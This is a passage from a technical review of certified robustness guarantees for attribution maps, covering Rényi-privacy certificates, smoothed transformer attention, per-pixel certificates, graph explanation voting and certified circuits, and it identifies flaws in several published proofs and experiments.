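The Gaussian lemma applies to one score at a time. Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, instead treat the map as a whole. An attribution map scaled so that its scores add up to 1 is a probability distribution over pixels, and results from data privacy limit how much such a distribution can change when the input changes. They claim guarantees for perturbations in every norm from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$, but their argument fails for $\ell_\infty$. It works for $\ell_2$, where it sometimes certifies more than the Gaussian pairwise test and sometimes less.

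### Privacy as insensitivity

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about people without exposing anyone's data. The analyst adds randomness to a computation, so its output follows a probability distribution. The computation is private if changing one person's record barely changes that distribution, because an observer can then learn little about the record from the output. The standard definition limits the factor by which the probability of any outcome can change.

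For attribution maps, the image replaces the database and a perturbation replaces the changed record. Differential privacy makes the output insensitive to small changes in the input, which is the property a certificate needs. Dwork and Lei connected privacy with robust statistics in 2009.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, replaced the limit on every single outcome with a limit on a kind of average, the Rényi divergence. For distributions $P=(p_i)$ and $Q=(q_i)$ and an order $\alpha>1$, it is

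$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the risk $\alpha$ in the sampling bounds.) The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. Near order 1 it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$. As the order grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio $p_i/q_i$, which is the quantity in the standard definition of privacy.

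The maps $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1)$ differ by a swap of two features. Their Rényi divergence is 0.041 near order 1, 0.080 at order 2 and $\ln 1.5\approx0.405$ as the order goes to infinity. It rises because higher orders give more weight to the largest ratio between corresponding entries, which lower orders average with the features that did not change.

### Noise, ranks and points

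Rényi-Robust-Smooth, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds random noise to $T$ copies of the input and computes the base map of each. It keeps only the ranking of the pixels in each map and gives the pixel in rank $j$ a score of $v_j$ points. The scoring vector $v$ satisfies $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge v_d\ge0$, and its entries add up to 1. The smoothed map assigns each pixel its average score over the $T$ copies. With $v=(0.5,0.3,0.2,0)$, a pixel that ranks first in half of the copies and third in the other half scores 0.35.

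Sparsified SmoothGrad is, up to scale, the special case that gives equal points to the top $\tau d$ ranks and none to the rest. Liu and colleagues instead let the points fall gradually, using $v_i\propto1/(1+e^{\eta(i-k^*)})$ with $\eta=10^{-4}$, where $k^*$ sets the midpoint of the decline. The points take about 44,000 ranks to fall from 90% to 10% of their maximum, so a pixel that drops a few hundred places in one noisy copy loses very little.

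The noise comes from the generalised normal distribution, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-|z/\sigma^*|^b)$, where $\sigma^*$ is a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$. The shape parameter $b$ is 1 for the Laplace distribution and 2 for the Gaussian, and larger values make the density flatter in the middle and its tails thinner. Liu and colleagues choose $b$ according to the norm of the expected attack, using 1 for $\ell_1$, 2 for other norms up to $\ell_2$, and larger even numbers for higher norms.

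### Why the smoothed map cannot move further than the noisy input

The smoothed map $m$ is the probability distribution of a pixel picked by a random procedure. The procedure draws one noisy copy of $x$, ranks its pixels, and picks one with probability equal to its points. The probability of picking pixel $i$ is therefore its average number of points over the noisy copies, which is its score $m_i$ in the smoothed map. The same procedure applied to a perturbed input $\tilde x$ gives the smoothed map $\tilde m$.

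Everything that happens after the noise is the same procedure for both inputs, and no procedure can raise the divergence between the two distributions it starts from. Therefore

$$D_\alpha(m\,\|\,\tilde m)\;\le\;D_\alpha(x+\epsilon\,\|\,\tilde x+\epsilon).$$

Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property. A procedure can do only two things to the outcomes, split them at random or merge them. Splitting multiplies $p_i$ and $q_i$ by the same fractions, which leaves the sum in the definition unchanged. Merging can only lower it, because $t^\alpha$ is convex and hence

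$$(p_1+p_2)^\alpha(q_1+q_2)^{1-\alpha}\;\le\;p_1^\alpha q_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^\alpha q_2^{1-\alpha}.$$

With Gaussian noise, the right-hand side is easy to compute. Write $s=\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ for the perturbation in standard deviations. At points drawn from the second Gaussian, the logarithm of the density ratio is normal with mean $-s^2/2$ and variance $s^2$. The average of the ratio to the power $\alpha$ is then $\exp(\alpha(\alpha-1)s^2/2)$, so

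$$D_\alpha(m\,\|\,\tilde m)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Neither the number of pixels nor the network appears in this bound.

Liu and colleagues reach the same result through an inequality for sums of powers. In the 2021 version, they define the divergence between maps with a product over the pixels, but they clearly mean a sum, which their later steps need. With a product, the map $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ would have a divergence of $\ln(0.0024)/(\alpha-1)$ from itself, which is negative instead of zero.

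### How much divergence it takes to change the top k

The remaining step is to find the smallest divergence between $m$ and any map that has lost $r$ of the original top $k$ features. If the noise keeps the divergence below that threshold, at least $k-r+1$ of them must stay. Let $m_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest score, and let $S$ contain the last $r$ ranks inside the top $k$ and the first $r$ ranks outside it. The threshold of Liu and colleagues is

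$$\varepsilon_{\text{robust}}=-\ln\left(2r\left(\frac{1}{2r}\sum_{i\in S}m_{[i]}^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}+\sum_{i\notin S}m_{[i]}\right).$$

The formula assumes that replacing $r$ features takes the least change when all $2r$ scores in $S$ become equal, so that the slightest further change swaps them, while the other scores keep their proportions. For $k=1$, it reduces to a formula that Bai Li and colleagues used in 2019 to certify a classifier's label.

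For $r=1$, which means that all top $k$ features must stay, and an order near 1, the threshold simplifies to

$$-\ln\left(1-\big(\sqrt{m_{[k]}}-\sqrt{m_{[k+1]}}\big)^2\right).$$

For scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with $k=2$, the features at the boundary have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, so the threshold is $-\ln(1-0.0101)\approx0.01015$. Setting $\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ equal to this threshold gives a certified radius of $\sigma\sqrt{2\times0.01015}\approx0.1425\sigma$. Order 2 gives $0.1421\sigma$, and the radius shrinks towards zero at very high orders.

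For the same two scores, the Gaussian pairwise test certifies a larger radius, $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(0.3)-\Phi^{-1}(0.2))\approx0.159\sigma$. When every top feature must stay in the top $k$, the privacy argument can never certify a larger radius than the pairwise test, because its bound must also hold for a base map that gives all its points to feature $k$ in one half-space and to feature $k+1$ in the opposite half-space. For that map, the two features change places exactly at the pairwise radius.

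The comparison can reverse when some of the top features are allowed to leave the top $k$. The pairwise test assumes the worst case for each feature independently, whereas the divergence limits all the changes together. Suppose that 10 pixels score 0.09, another 10 score 0.01, and each noisy copy assigns its entire score to a single pixel. With $k=10$, the certified radii are as follows.

| Guarantee | Gaussian pairwise test | Rényi bound, order near 1 |
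|---|---|---|
| All ten stay | 0.49σ | 0.29σ |
| At least eight stay | 0.49σ | 0.51σ |
| At least one stays | 0.49σ | 1.01σ |

The advantage depends on the scoring vector. If each copy divided its points equally among ten pixels, no score could exceed 0.1, and rescaling would turn scores of 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.9 and 0.1. The pairwise test would then guarantee that all ten stay for perturbations up to 1.28σ, while the Rényi bound would not change.

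The threshold has an error of its own when $r$ is 2 or more. Take scores of 0.6, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13, with $k=2$, and ask what it costs to replace both top features. At an order near 1 the formula brings all four scores to their geometric mean, 0.194, which gives

$$-\ln(4\times0.194)\approx0.253.$$

But the second feature doesn't have to move up to the common level, since it only needs to be below the two newcomers. Bringing just 0.6, 0.13 and 0.13 to their geometric mean, 0.216, and leaving 0.14 where it is costs

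$$-\ln(3\times0.216+0.14)\approx0.237.$$

A divergence of 0.24 is thus enough to replace both features, although the theorem guarantees that one stays.

A correct threshold must exclude from the tie any score already on the right side of it. A simpler, more cautious threshold comes from applying the formula for $r=1$ to the scores at ranks $k-r+1$ and $k+r$, which gives 0.188 here. It is valid because, if $r$ features have left the top $k$, some feature ranked $k-r+1$ or better has fallen behind one ranked $k+r$ or worse. In the 20-pixel example, every score has to move, so the original formula is correct.

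### The claim about ℓ∞ perturbations

For norms above $\ell_2$, Liu and colleagues rely on a lemma about generalised normal noise. They compute the divergence between the distribution of noise on a single number and a shifted copy of that distribution, then use the result as the bound for the whole image.

The noise is independent for each input value, so the divergences for the individual values add up. For an $\ell_2$ perturbation, the sum is $\alpha\sum_i\delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which the $\ell_2$ norm bounds regardless of the number of values $d$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can shift every value by the full amount, so the total can reach $d$ times the divergence for a single value.

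In the paper's experiments, the noise had shape 10 and $\sigma=0.1$, and the attack could change each value by about 0.03. At an order near 1, the lemma's formula bounds the divergence at 0.167 for one value, or about 25,000 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input. In the examples above, a divergence of 0.01 was enough to swap two features and 0.51 was enough to replace ten out of ten, so a bound of 25,000 doesn't rule out any change.

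Choosing a higher shape parameter increases the divergence here. Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ has a divergence of 0.045 for one value and about 6,800 in total. For small shifts, Fisher information determines the divergence, and the Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information of all distributions with a given variance.

A better proof could not close this gap. Suppose a base map depends only on the average of all input values. It ranks pixels in the left half of the image highest if the average is below some cutoff, and pixels in the right half highest otherwise. Averaging 150,528 noisy values shrinks the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.00026, so raising every value by 0.03 moves the average by 116 standard deviations. If the cutoff is midway between the original and shifted averages, the smoothed map moves almost entirely from the left half to the right, and none of the original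 top features remain on top. Real networks may not behave like this, but the theorem would have to hold for this base map too.

In 2020, three groups with Greg Yang, Aounon Kumar and Avrim Blum as first authors had already shown how general the obstacle is for classifiers smoothed in norms above $\ell_2$. Yang and colleagues proved that smoothing cannot give non-trivial guarantees beyond an $\ell_\infty$ radius of order $1/\sqrt d$ if the certifier uses only how often each label occurs under noise. Kumar and colleagues found the same rate for a wide class of noise drawn independently for each input value. They also showed that the Gaussian is the best choice, up to a constant factor, within the generalised normal family that Liu and colleagues use. Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that protects every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least order $\sqrt d$ times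 the radius on nearly all pixels. With a radius of 0.03 and $\sqrt d\approx388$, that product is 11.6, while pixel values run from 0 to 1.

These limits also apply to attribution maps, because a base map can place its highest scores in different regions depending on a classifier's label. A certificate covering every base map would therefore certify the classifier too. Liu and colleagues nevertheless repeat the $\ell_\infty$ claim in a later abstract of *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Renyi Differential Privacy*.

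The argument holds for $\ell_2$ with Gaussian noise, and for norms between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, because the $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation never exceeds its length in those norms. It also holds for $\ell_1$ with Laplace noise. An $\ell_\infty$ guarantee has to be converted from an $\ell_2$ guarantee in the usual way. For example, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.05 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 0.00013, or about a thirtieth of a grey level.

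### Measured overlap on VOC2007

The 2021 experiments on VOC2007 photographs used the image classifier VGG-16, with the input gradient as the base map. Liu and colleagues aimed a 300-step attack at the top 2,500 pixels of the plain gradient map, then computed two smoothed maps, their own and Sparsified SmoothGrad's, on the resulting image. They did not design an attack against either smoothed map, whereas Levine and colleagues had attacked their smoothed maps directly.

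Under this transferred attack, with 50 noisy copies, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept about 10% more of its top features than Sparsified SmoothGrad (about 12% more in the later abstract). With 30 copies, it kept 65.67%, almost 9 percentage points more than Sparsified SmoothGrad, and with 15 copies it kept 60.80%, 13 points more. With 5 copies, it kept more than twice as much as Sparsified SmoothGrad.

Ties probably explain part of the difference at small sample sizes. With five maps of zeros and ones, a pixel can have only six different scores, so thousands of pixels tie at the cutoff for the top $k$, and the standard version of Sparsified SmoothGrad orders them at random. Giving pixels points that decrease gradually with rank produces far fewer ties.

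Liu and colleagues also compared the measured overlap with their theoretical bound for three sizes of attack.

| Largest change to each value | Measured overlap | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| 0.03 | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| 0.04 | 62.8% | 27.1% |

The first row should have raised suspicion, because an attack aimed at a different map is unlikely to come within 0.2 percentage points of the worst case. The paper describes its bound as much tighter than that of Sparsified SmoothGrad and explains that converting the older bound from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ loosens it by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. The paper's own bound avoids a similar loosening only because it omits the sum over input values.

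With only 50 copies, even a correct $\ell_2$ certificate would also guarantee almost nothing because of sampling error. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated threshold vanishes as the number of copies grows, but their formulas for the attack size assume that the exact average is known.

The accuracy test counted how many of the top $k$ pixels fell inside the object's annotated box. Rényi-Robust-Smooth scored higher than Sparsified SmoothGrad, including a version that broke ties by the sum of the noisy maps, so its extra stability didn't come from failing to locate the object. But a network may also rely on the background, and a map that showed this correctly would score lower on this test.

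### Certificates for transformer attention

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, typically 196, and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the next layer. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they already form a distribution, and the privacy argument applies to them without a scoring vector. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to certify the top-k overlap of smoothed attention.

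Hu and colleagues' method, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, and passes the result to the transformer. Removing the noise is post-processing, so the bound $\alpha\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ holds regardless of how well the denoiser works. The denoiser is meant to give the transformer images like those it was trained on, a step that Sparsified SmoothGrad lacks. Hu and colleagues also require the distribution of predicted labels to stay close to the original.

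They take over the top-k argument of Liu and colleagues but arrive at a different threshold. In the notation above, it is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\left(2r\left(\frac{1}{2r}\sum_{i\in S}m_{[i]}^{\,\alpha}\right)^{\frac1\alpha}+\sum_{i\notin S}m_{[i]}\right).$$

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce both the proofs and the experiments. They could not follow the derivation of this threshold and replaced it with the one by Liu and colleagues. They had good reason to object to the lemma as printed, because it minimises the divergence over maps that keep the required overlap when it should minimise over maps that violate it.

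The formula itself is sound for $r=1$. Hu and colleagues' threshold measures divergence from the original map to the changed one, while Liu and colleagues' measures it from the changed map to the original. Gaussian noise gives the same limit in both directions, so either threshold is valid. For scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they give radii of 0.1419σ and 0.1425σ. Both formulas assume that all $2r$ scores tie, so both can be too high for larger $r$. The revised theorem of Kurek and colleagues has the same error, and its inequality is also reversed. Their proof requires the noise variance to be above both of its limits, but the theorem requires it to be below the larger one.

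For $\ell_\infty$, Hu and colleagues keep Gaussian noise and multiply its variance by $d$ instead of reusing the faulty noise lemma. This scaling is correct because $\|\delta\|_2^2\le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty^2$. Their algorithm then divides the $\ell_2$ radius by $d$, though dividing by $\sqrt d$ would be enough. For an input of 150,528 values, the resulting radius is 388 times smaller than it needs to be.

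The experiments went far beyond what the theorem covers. The standard deviation of the noise and the $\ell_\infty$ limit of the attack were both 8/255. If an attack changes every input value by the full limit, the divergence between the noisy inputs at an order near 1 is $d/2$, or about 75,000. To check their certified radius $R$, Hu and colleagues searched for perturbations of size $1.5R$ and $2R$ that changed the predicted label, and found them for 23% and 64% of ImageNet images. This suggests the radius isn't very loose for labels, but the search didn't test whether the attention map changes.

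Most of the measurements assess how well the attacked map matches the outline of the object. On ImageNet, smoothing raised the share of correctly marked pixels from 73% to 76% for a standard transformer and an attribution method that combines attention with gradients. Kurek and colleagues measured 73% and 77%, but found that smoothing did not help every map. With the raw attention weights of DeiT, another vision transformer, it lowered the share from 66% to 60%. None of these figures is a top-k overlap between the maps before and after the attack, which is the quantity the theorem bounds.

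The original figures are also strangely regular. Kurek and colleagues point out that the differences between methods and models follow one fixed pattern in all but two cells of the results table, while their own results vary. They asked twice for the current code but did not receive it.

Hu and colleagues took about ten hours to smooth 4,276 images with two noisy copies each, compared with one hour without smoothing. A certificate needs many more copies. They mention 100,000 repetitions as an example and report 0.32 seconds for each denoising run, so one image would take almost nine hours.

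## Certifying each pixel separately

Suppose the top fifth of an attribution map for a medical scan contains 10,000 pixels, 500 of which cover a lesion. A guaranteed top-k overlap of 80% allows 2,000 of the 10,000 to drop out, and these could include all 500 lesion pixels. Conversely, if thousands of background pixels are close to the cutoff, the guaranteed overlap is low even when the lesion pixels never leave the top fifth. Anani and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each pixel its own certificate. Their three-colour map marks every pixel as stably important, stably unimportant or undecided.

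### Attribution as segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as "road" or "pedestrian" in a traffic scene. To certify these classes, *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) fixes one radius in advance and lets the certifier abstain on any pixel that does not reach it. A single pixel with an unstable class would defeat certification if the method treated the complete labelling as one output or certified every pixel and reported the smallest radius.

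A sparsified map is a segmentation with two classes, 1 for the top $K$% of pixels and 0 for the rest. Let $p_i$ be the probability that pixel $i$ gets a 1 when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the image. For a threshold $\tau$ between 1/2 and 1, the rule is

$$\text{label}_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_i>\tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-p_i>\tau,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with certified radius}\quad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

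The radius follows from the Gaussian lemma. If a pixel gets its label in more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies, a perturbation of length $R$ cannot push that share below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-R/\sigma)=\Phi(0)=1/2$. Since there are only two classes, the label keeps its majority as long as its share stays above one half. The argument uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it works for any attribution method.

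By default, Anani and colleagues use $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.674$, the radius is $0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$. Their two larger radii, 0.17 and 0.22, come from $\sigma=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.33$ at the same threshold. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 can change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one grey level each.

Fischer and colleagues state a stronger theorem, which Anani and colleagues adopt, that a pixel labelled by the certifier keeps its label throughout the ball, with no abstention. The proof does not establish this, because it relies on Cohen and colleagues' result about the majority class, which involves no threshold. Suppose a pixel gets a 1 in 80% of noisy copies. A perturbation of length 0.10 can lower that share to $\Phi(0.842-0.667)\approx0.57$. The majority is still 1, but 0.57 is below the threshold,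 so the certifier would abstain on the perturbed image. Only pixels that start above $\Phi(2\times0.674)\approx0.91$ are sure to keep their label. A pixel that starts undecided at 70% can also rise to 88%, which is enough for a label.

A pixel certified as important may become undecided after a permitted perturbation, but its true majority class cannot switch to unimportant.

### How many noisy maps must agree

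By default, the certifier estimates $p_i$ from only 100 noisy copies of the image. The procedure of Fischer and colleagues uses one batch of copies to choose a candidate label for each pixel and a separate batch to test it, since using the same copies for both would bias the test. The test computes how likely the observed agreement would be if the label's true share were only $\tau$, and the pixel keeps its label if that probability is small enough.

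For a single pixel and an accepted risk of $\alpha=0.001$, 89 of the 100 maps must agree. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, however, and testing each at a risk of 0.001 could produce about 50 false certificates per image. The Bonferroni correction divides the risk by the number of tests, which leaves $0.001/50{,}176\approx2.0\times10^{-8}$ per pixel. The relevant binomial probabilities are

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(100,\,0.75)\ge95]\approx1.2\times10^{-7},\qquad \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(100,\,0.75)\ge96]\approx1.8\times10^{-8}.$$

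So a pixel needs at least 96 agreeing maps to pass. An earlier segmentation certifier from the same group, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), uses this plain correction. Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's refinement, which sorts the pixels by strength of evidence and relaxes the requirement as more of them pass. It helps little here, because the requirement drops to 95 only after about 83% of the pixels have passed at 96.

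The gap between 75 and 96 means many undecided pixels are stable. A pixel with a true share of 90% is well above the threshold but has only about a 2% chance of reaching 96 agreeing maps. With many more copies, the certifier would almost always label it.

When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for every method. By the same arithmetic, this had to happen with 100 copies, however stable the maps were. A pixel whose true share is 95% gets a unanimous vote with probability $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, which exceeds the accepted risk for a single pixel even before any correction. Under Bonferroni, certifying a unanimous pixel at this threshold would take 346 copies, and with 100 copies no threshold above about 0.84 can certify anything, which caps the radius at roughly $0.98\sigma$.

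### Twelve methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues applied the certifier to five networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images from the ImageNet validation set, drawn at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. The twelve attribution methods fall into three families.

- Five methods pass information backwards from the output: the input gradient, integrated gradients, Input × Gradient, Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn.
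- Five methods weight the activations of a convolutional layer: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Two methods hide parts of the image and watch the output. Occlusion slides a small mask across it, while RISE applies 6,000 random masks and averages the results.

They computed each map at both the input and the network's last spatial layer, except that LRP and CAM have no version for the transformer. Last-layer maps are coarse. In ResNet-18 they have 7 × 7 positions, and the method enlarges them to the size of the image, so 50,176 certificates come from 49 scores.

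The first of their three metrics is the certified share, the percentage of pixels that get a label. At the input, RISE had the highest share at every radius and LRP came second. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and Input × Gradient were all close to zero. Anani and colleagues say this is because such methods depend on the size of the input values, but the plain gradient, which does not multiply by the input, also failed. The small sample may explain some of the failure. Levine and colleagues obtained useful overlap guarantees from ImageNet gradients, though with 8,192 noisy copies and a radius of only 0.03.

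RISE did far better than Occlusion at the input, which Anani and colleagues attribute to random masking, but averaging could explain it equally well. Each RISE mask leaves about a tenth of the image visible, so a pixel's score combines about 600 masked outputs, and because the masks are coarse, neighbouring pixels get similar scores. At the last layer, Occlusion and the activation methods had much higher certified shares than at the input, at least on the convolutional networks. On the transformer, the activation methods remained weak and RISE still did best.

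The certified share also depends on $K$ for reasons unrelated to the map's quality. Suppose a method ranked the pixels at random for every noisy copy. With $K=50$, each pixel would get a 1 half of the time and the certifier would abstain everywhere. With $K=5$, each pixel would get a 0 in 95% of the copies, which is above the threshold. About 44% of the pixels would then reach 96 agreeing maps, and with enough copies all of them would count as stably unimportant. These certificates would be true but would carry no information about the image. When Anani and colleagues lowered $K$, certified pixels shifted from important to unimportant, so at small $K$ the pixels certified as 1 are the ones to look at.

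In the LRP map for a picture of a fish, the certified pixels covered the area around the eye at $K=5$ and the whole fish at $K=50$. Overlaying the maps for several values of $K$ shows levels of importance, which recovers some of the differences that a single sparsified map discards.

### Certified localisation and deletion

Stability is worth little if the map highlights the wrong things, so the other two metrics test what the certified pixels show. For the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, the experimenter joins four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and asks for the attribution map of one class. Certified GridPG is the fraction of the pixels certified as 1 that lie in the correct quarter:

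$$\text{Certified GridPG}=\frac{\text{pixels certified as 1 in the correct quarter}}{\text{pixels certified as 1 in the whole grid}}.$$

Anani and colleagues used 100 grids of 448 × 448 pixels, for which chance level is 25%. Each grid has four times as many pixels as a single image, so under plain Bonferroni correction, 97 of the 100 noisy maps must agree on a pixel to certify it.

With $K=10$ on ResNet-18, LRP, RISE and Occlusion scored close to 100% at the input, as did CAM and Grad-CAM at the last layer. Scores improve at small $K$ partly because fewer top pixels have to fit into the correct quarter of the grid. When $K=50$, the top pixels fill half of the grid, so at most half of them fit into that quarter, and a map that certified them all could not score above 50%. A method can score higher only by abstaining on misplaced pixels. High scores are hard to interpret, however, when abstention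 leaves few certified pixels. On ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50-2, gradient methods had the highest Certified GridPG scores at the input but almost no certified pixels.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified share and Certified GridPG as constant within the certified radius. This does not follow from the theorem, even in its stronger form, because a perturbation can change both numbers by turning undecided pixels into certified ones.

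The deletion test blanks out the pixels certified as 1, starting with those at the smallest $K$, and records the network's confidence in the original class after each step. A steep fall suggests the network relied on these pixels. At the input, LRP and RISE caused the steepest fall on ResNet-18 and Grad-CAM the shallowest. The test favours methods with many certified pixels, because it blanks out more of the image for them at each step. At the last layer, the first deletion changed the predicted class for most methods, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

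Anani and colleagues judge that RISE and LRP offer the best balance across the three metrics. The evidence for RISE is broader because it includes the transformer. However, RISE takes a lot of computation, requiring 600,000 masked images for 100 noisy copies.

### Stable maps that ignore the image

In the last-layer results, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certified shares on the convolutional networks, and on ResNet-18 their shares hardly changed as the noise increased. But their localisation was no better than chance. Anani and colleagues describe the maps as nearly constant, with a grid-like pattern, and attribute this to max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window.

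This explanation fits VGG networks, which have a max-pooling step right after the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that in VGG-11, the whole gradient goes to the largest activation in each window, which produces a checkerboard pattern. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same pattern for VGG-19.

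ResNet-18 has average pooling at that point, and here the reason is simpler. Let $A_{c,u}$ be the activation of channel $c$ at position $u$ of the last layer. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions and takes a weighted sum, so the class score and its gradient are

$$f=b+\sum_c \frac{w_c}{49}\sum_u A_{c,u},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{c,u}}=\frac{w_c}{49}.$$

The gradient depends on neither the position nor the image, so every position gets the same score in every image, with or without noise. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and there are none between the output of the last block and the class score, so the two methods produce the same map. Any visible pattern presumably comes from rounding errors when the map is enlarged.

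How the code handles ties then determines the labels. In the grid examples, Anani and colleagues report that every pixel of these maps was certified as 0 at $K=50$. This is impossible under their definition. Half of the pixels get a 1 in each noisy copy, so at most two thirds could get a 0 in more than 75% of the copies. The code probably compares scores with a cutoff and gives a 0 to every pixel whose score equals the cutoff.

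The deletion test did not expose these maps either. Removing their certified pixels from single images made the network's confidence fall sharply, probably because blanking out a regular grid damages any picture. Only the localisation test showed that the maps were uninformative. An uninformative map can receive any certificate in this field, since a map that never changes satisfies any limit on change.

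### Votes on the edges of a graph

Certification by voting does not require Gaussian noise. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An explanation is the $k$ edges with the highest importance scores, and an attacker adds or deletes edges. The paper's method, XGNNCert, limits how many votes each added or deleted edge can affect.

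A hash function assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, which splits the graph into $T$ subgraphs. Because each edge belongs to exactly one group, changing $M$ edges alters at most $M$ subgraphs. The subgraphs are too sparse to explain on their own, so Li and colleagues fill each one with groups of edges from the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. The complete graph doesn't depend on the input's edges, so the attacker cannot influence the edges added this way.

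The classifier then votes on the label, one vote per subgraph. Each subgraph that agrees with the majority label also votes for the edges its explainer scores highly. The attacker can take at most $M$ votes from an original explanation edge and give at most $M$ to a rival. At least $\lambda$ of the $k$ edges therefore remain if

$$n_{\text{edge}}-n_{\text{rival}}>2M,$$

where $n_{\text{edge}}$ is the vote count of the $\lambda$-th explanation edge and $n_{\text{rival}}$ that of the $(k-\lambda+1)$-th strongest competitor, including edges the attacker might add. With 50 votes against 37, the difference of 13 covers six changed edges. The winning label needs a similar lead. Since no sampling is involved in the bound, the guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. But it counts surviving edges without identifying them, so in this respect it resembles the overlap certificates more than the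 pixel certificates.

On synthetic graphs that contain a house-shaped motif, Li and colleagues guarantee that at least two explanation edges survive when the attacker changes 6.2 edges on average. This is a large attack, since the graphs average fewer than 16 edges. However, they assume that the attacker never deletes an explanation edge, reasoning that someone would notice. Without this assumption, six deletions could remove the entire six-edge house, and voting could not recover it.

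With the filling from the complete graph, explanations on the house graphs matched the known motif with 72.5% accuracy, close to the original explainer's 74.0%. Without it, accuracy fell to 5.3% and the certificates covered no changes. The loss relative to the original explainer was larger on real molecules with a benzene ring, where accuracy went from 55.2% to 49.7% at the best setting. Under an actual attack that changed two edges, 1.4% of the explanation edges changed on the benzene data, compared with 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence with no proven guarantee. The hash uses the numbering of the nodes, so renumbering the same molecule can change the result, although Li and colleagues found the effect small.

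### Votes on the parts of a network

A circuit is a part of a neural network that is sufficient for some behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find circuits by running the network on a set of examples and keeping the neurons or connections that matter most, but a slightly different set of examples can give a different circuit. In *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the perturbation adds, removes or replaces an example in this set instead of changing an image.

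The certifier deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the discovery algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each neuron or connection then gets the label "in", "out" or "abstain" by the same threshold rule as a pixel. To see why this limits the effect of edits, replace $r$ examples and apply the same random deletions to both versions of the set. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ all the replaced examples disappear and the remainders are identical. A component's vote share can therefore change by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. Replacement is the worst kind of edit, and a share above $\tau$ remains a majority as long as

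$$\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\le\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}}.$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$. This gives 1.17, which rounds down to a radius of one edit in a set of 50 images.

They state that the certified circuit does not change within this radius, but the proof again covers only the majority. Suppose the discovery algorithm includes a neuron unless one particular image is present. Without that image, the neuron's share is 100%. Swapping the image in lowers the share to 60%, because the image survives deletion 40% of the time. The certifier then abstains on the neuron, and since the certified circuit contains only components labelled "in", the neuron drops out after a single edit. This matters more for circuits than for pixel maps, which still show an undecided pixel as undecided.

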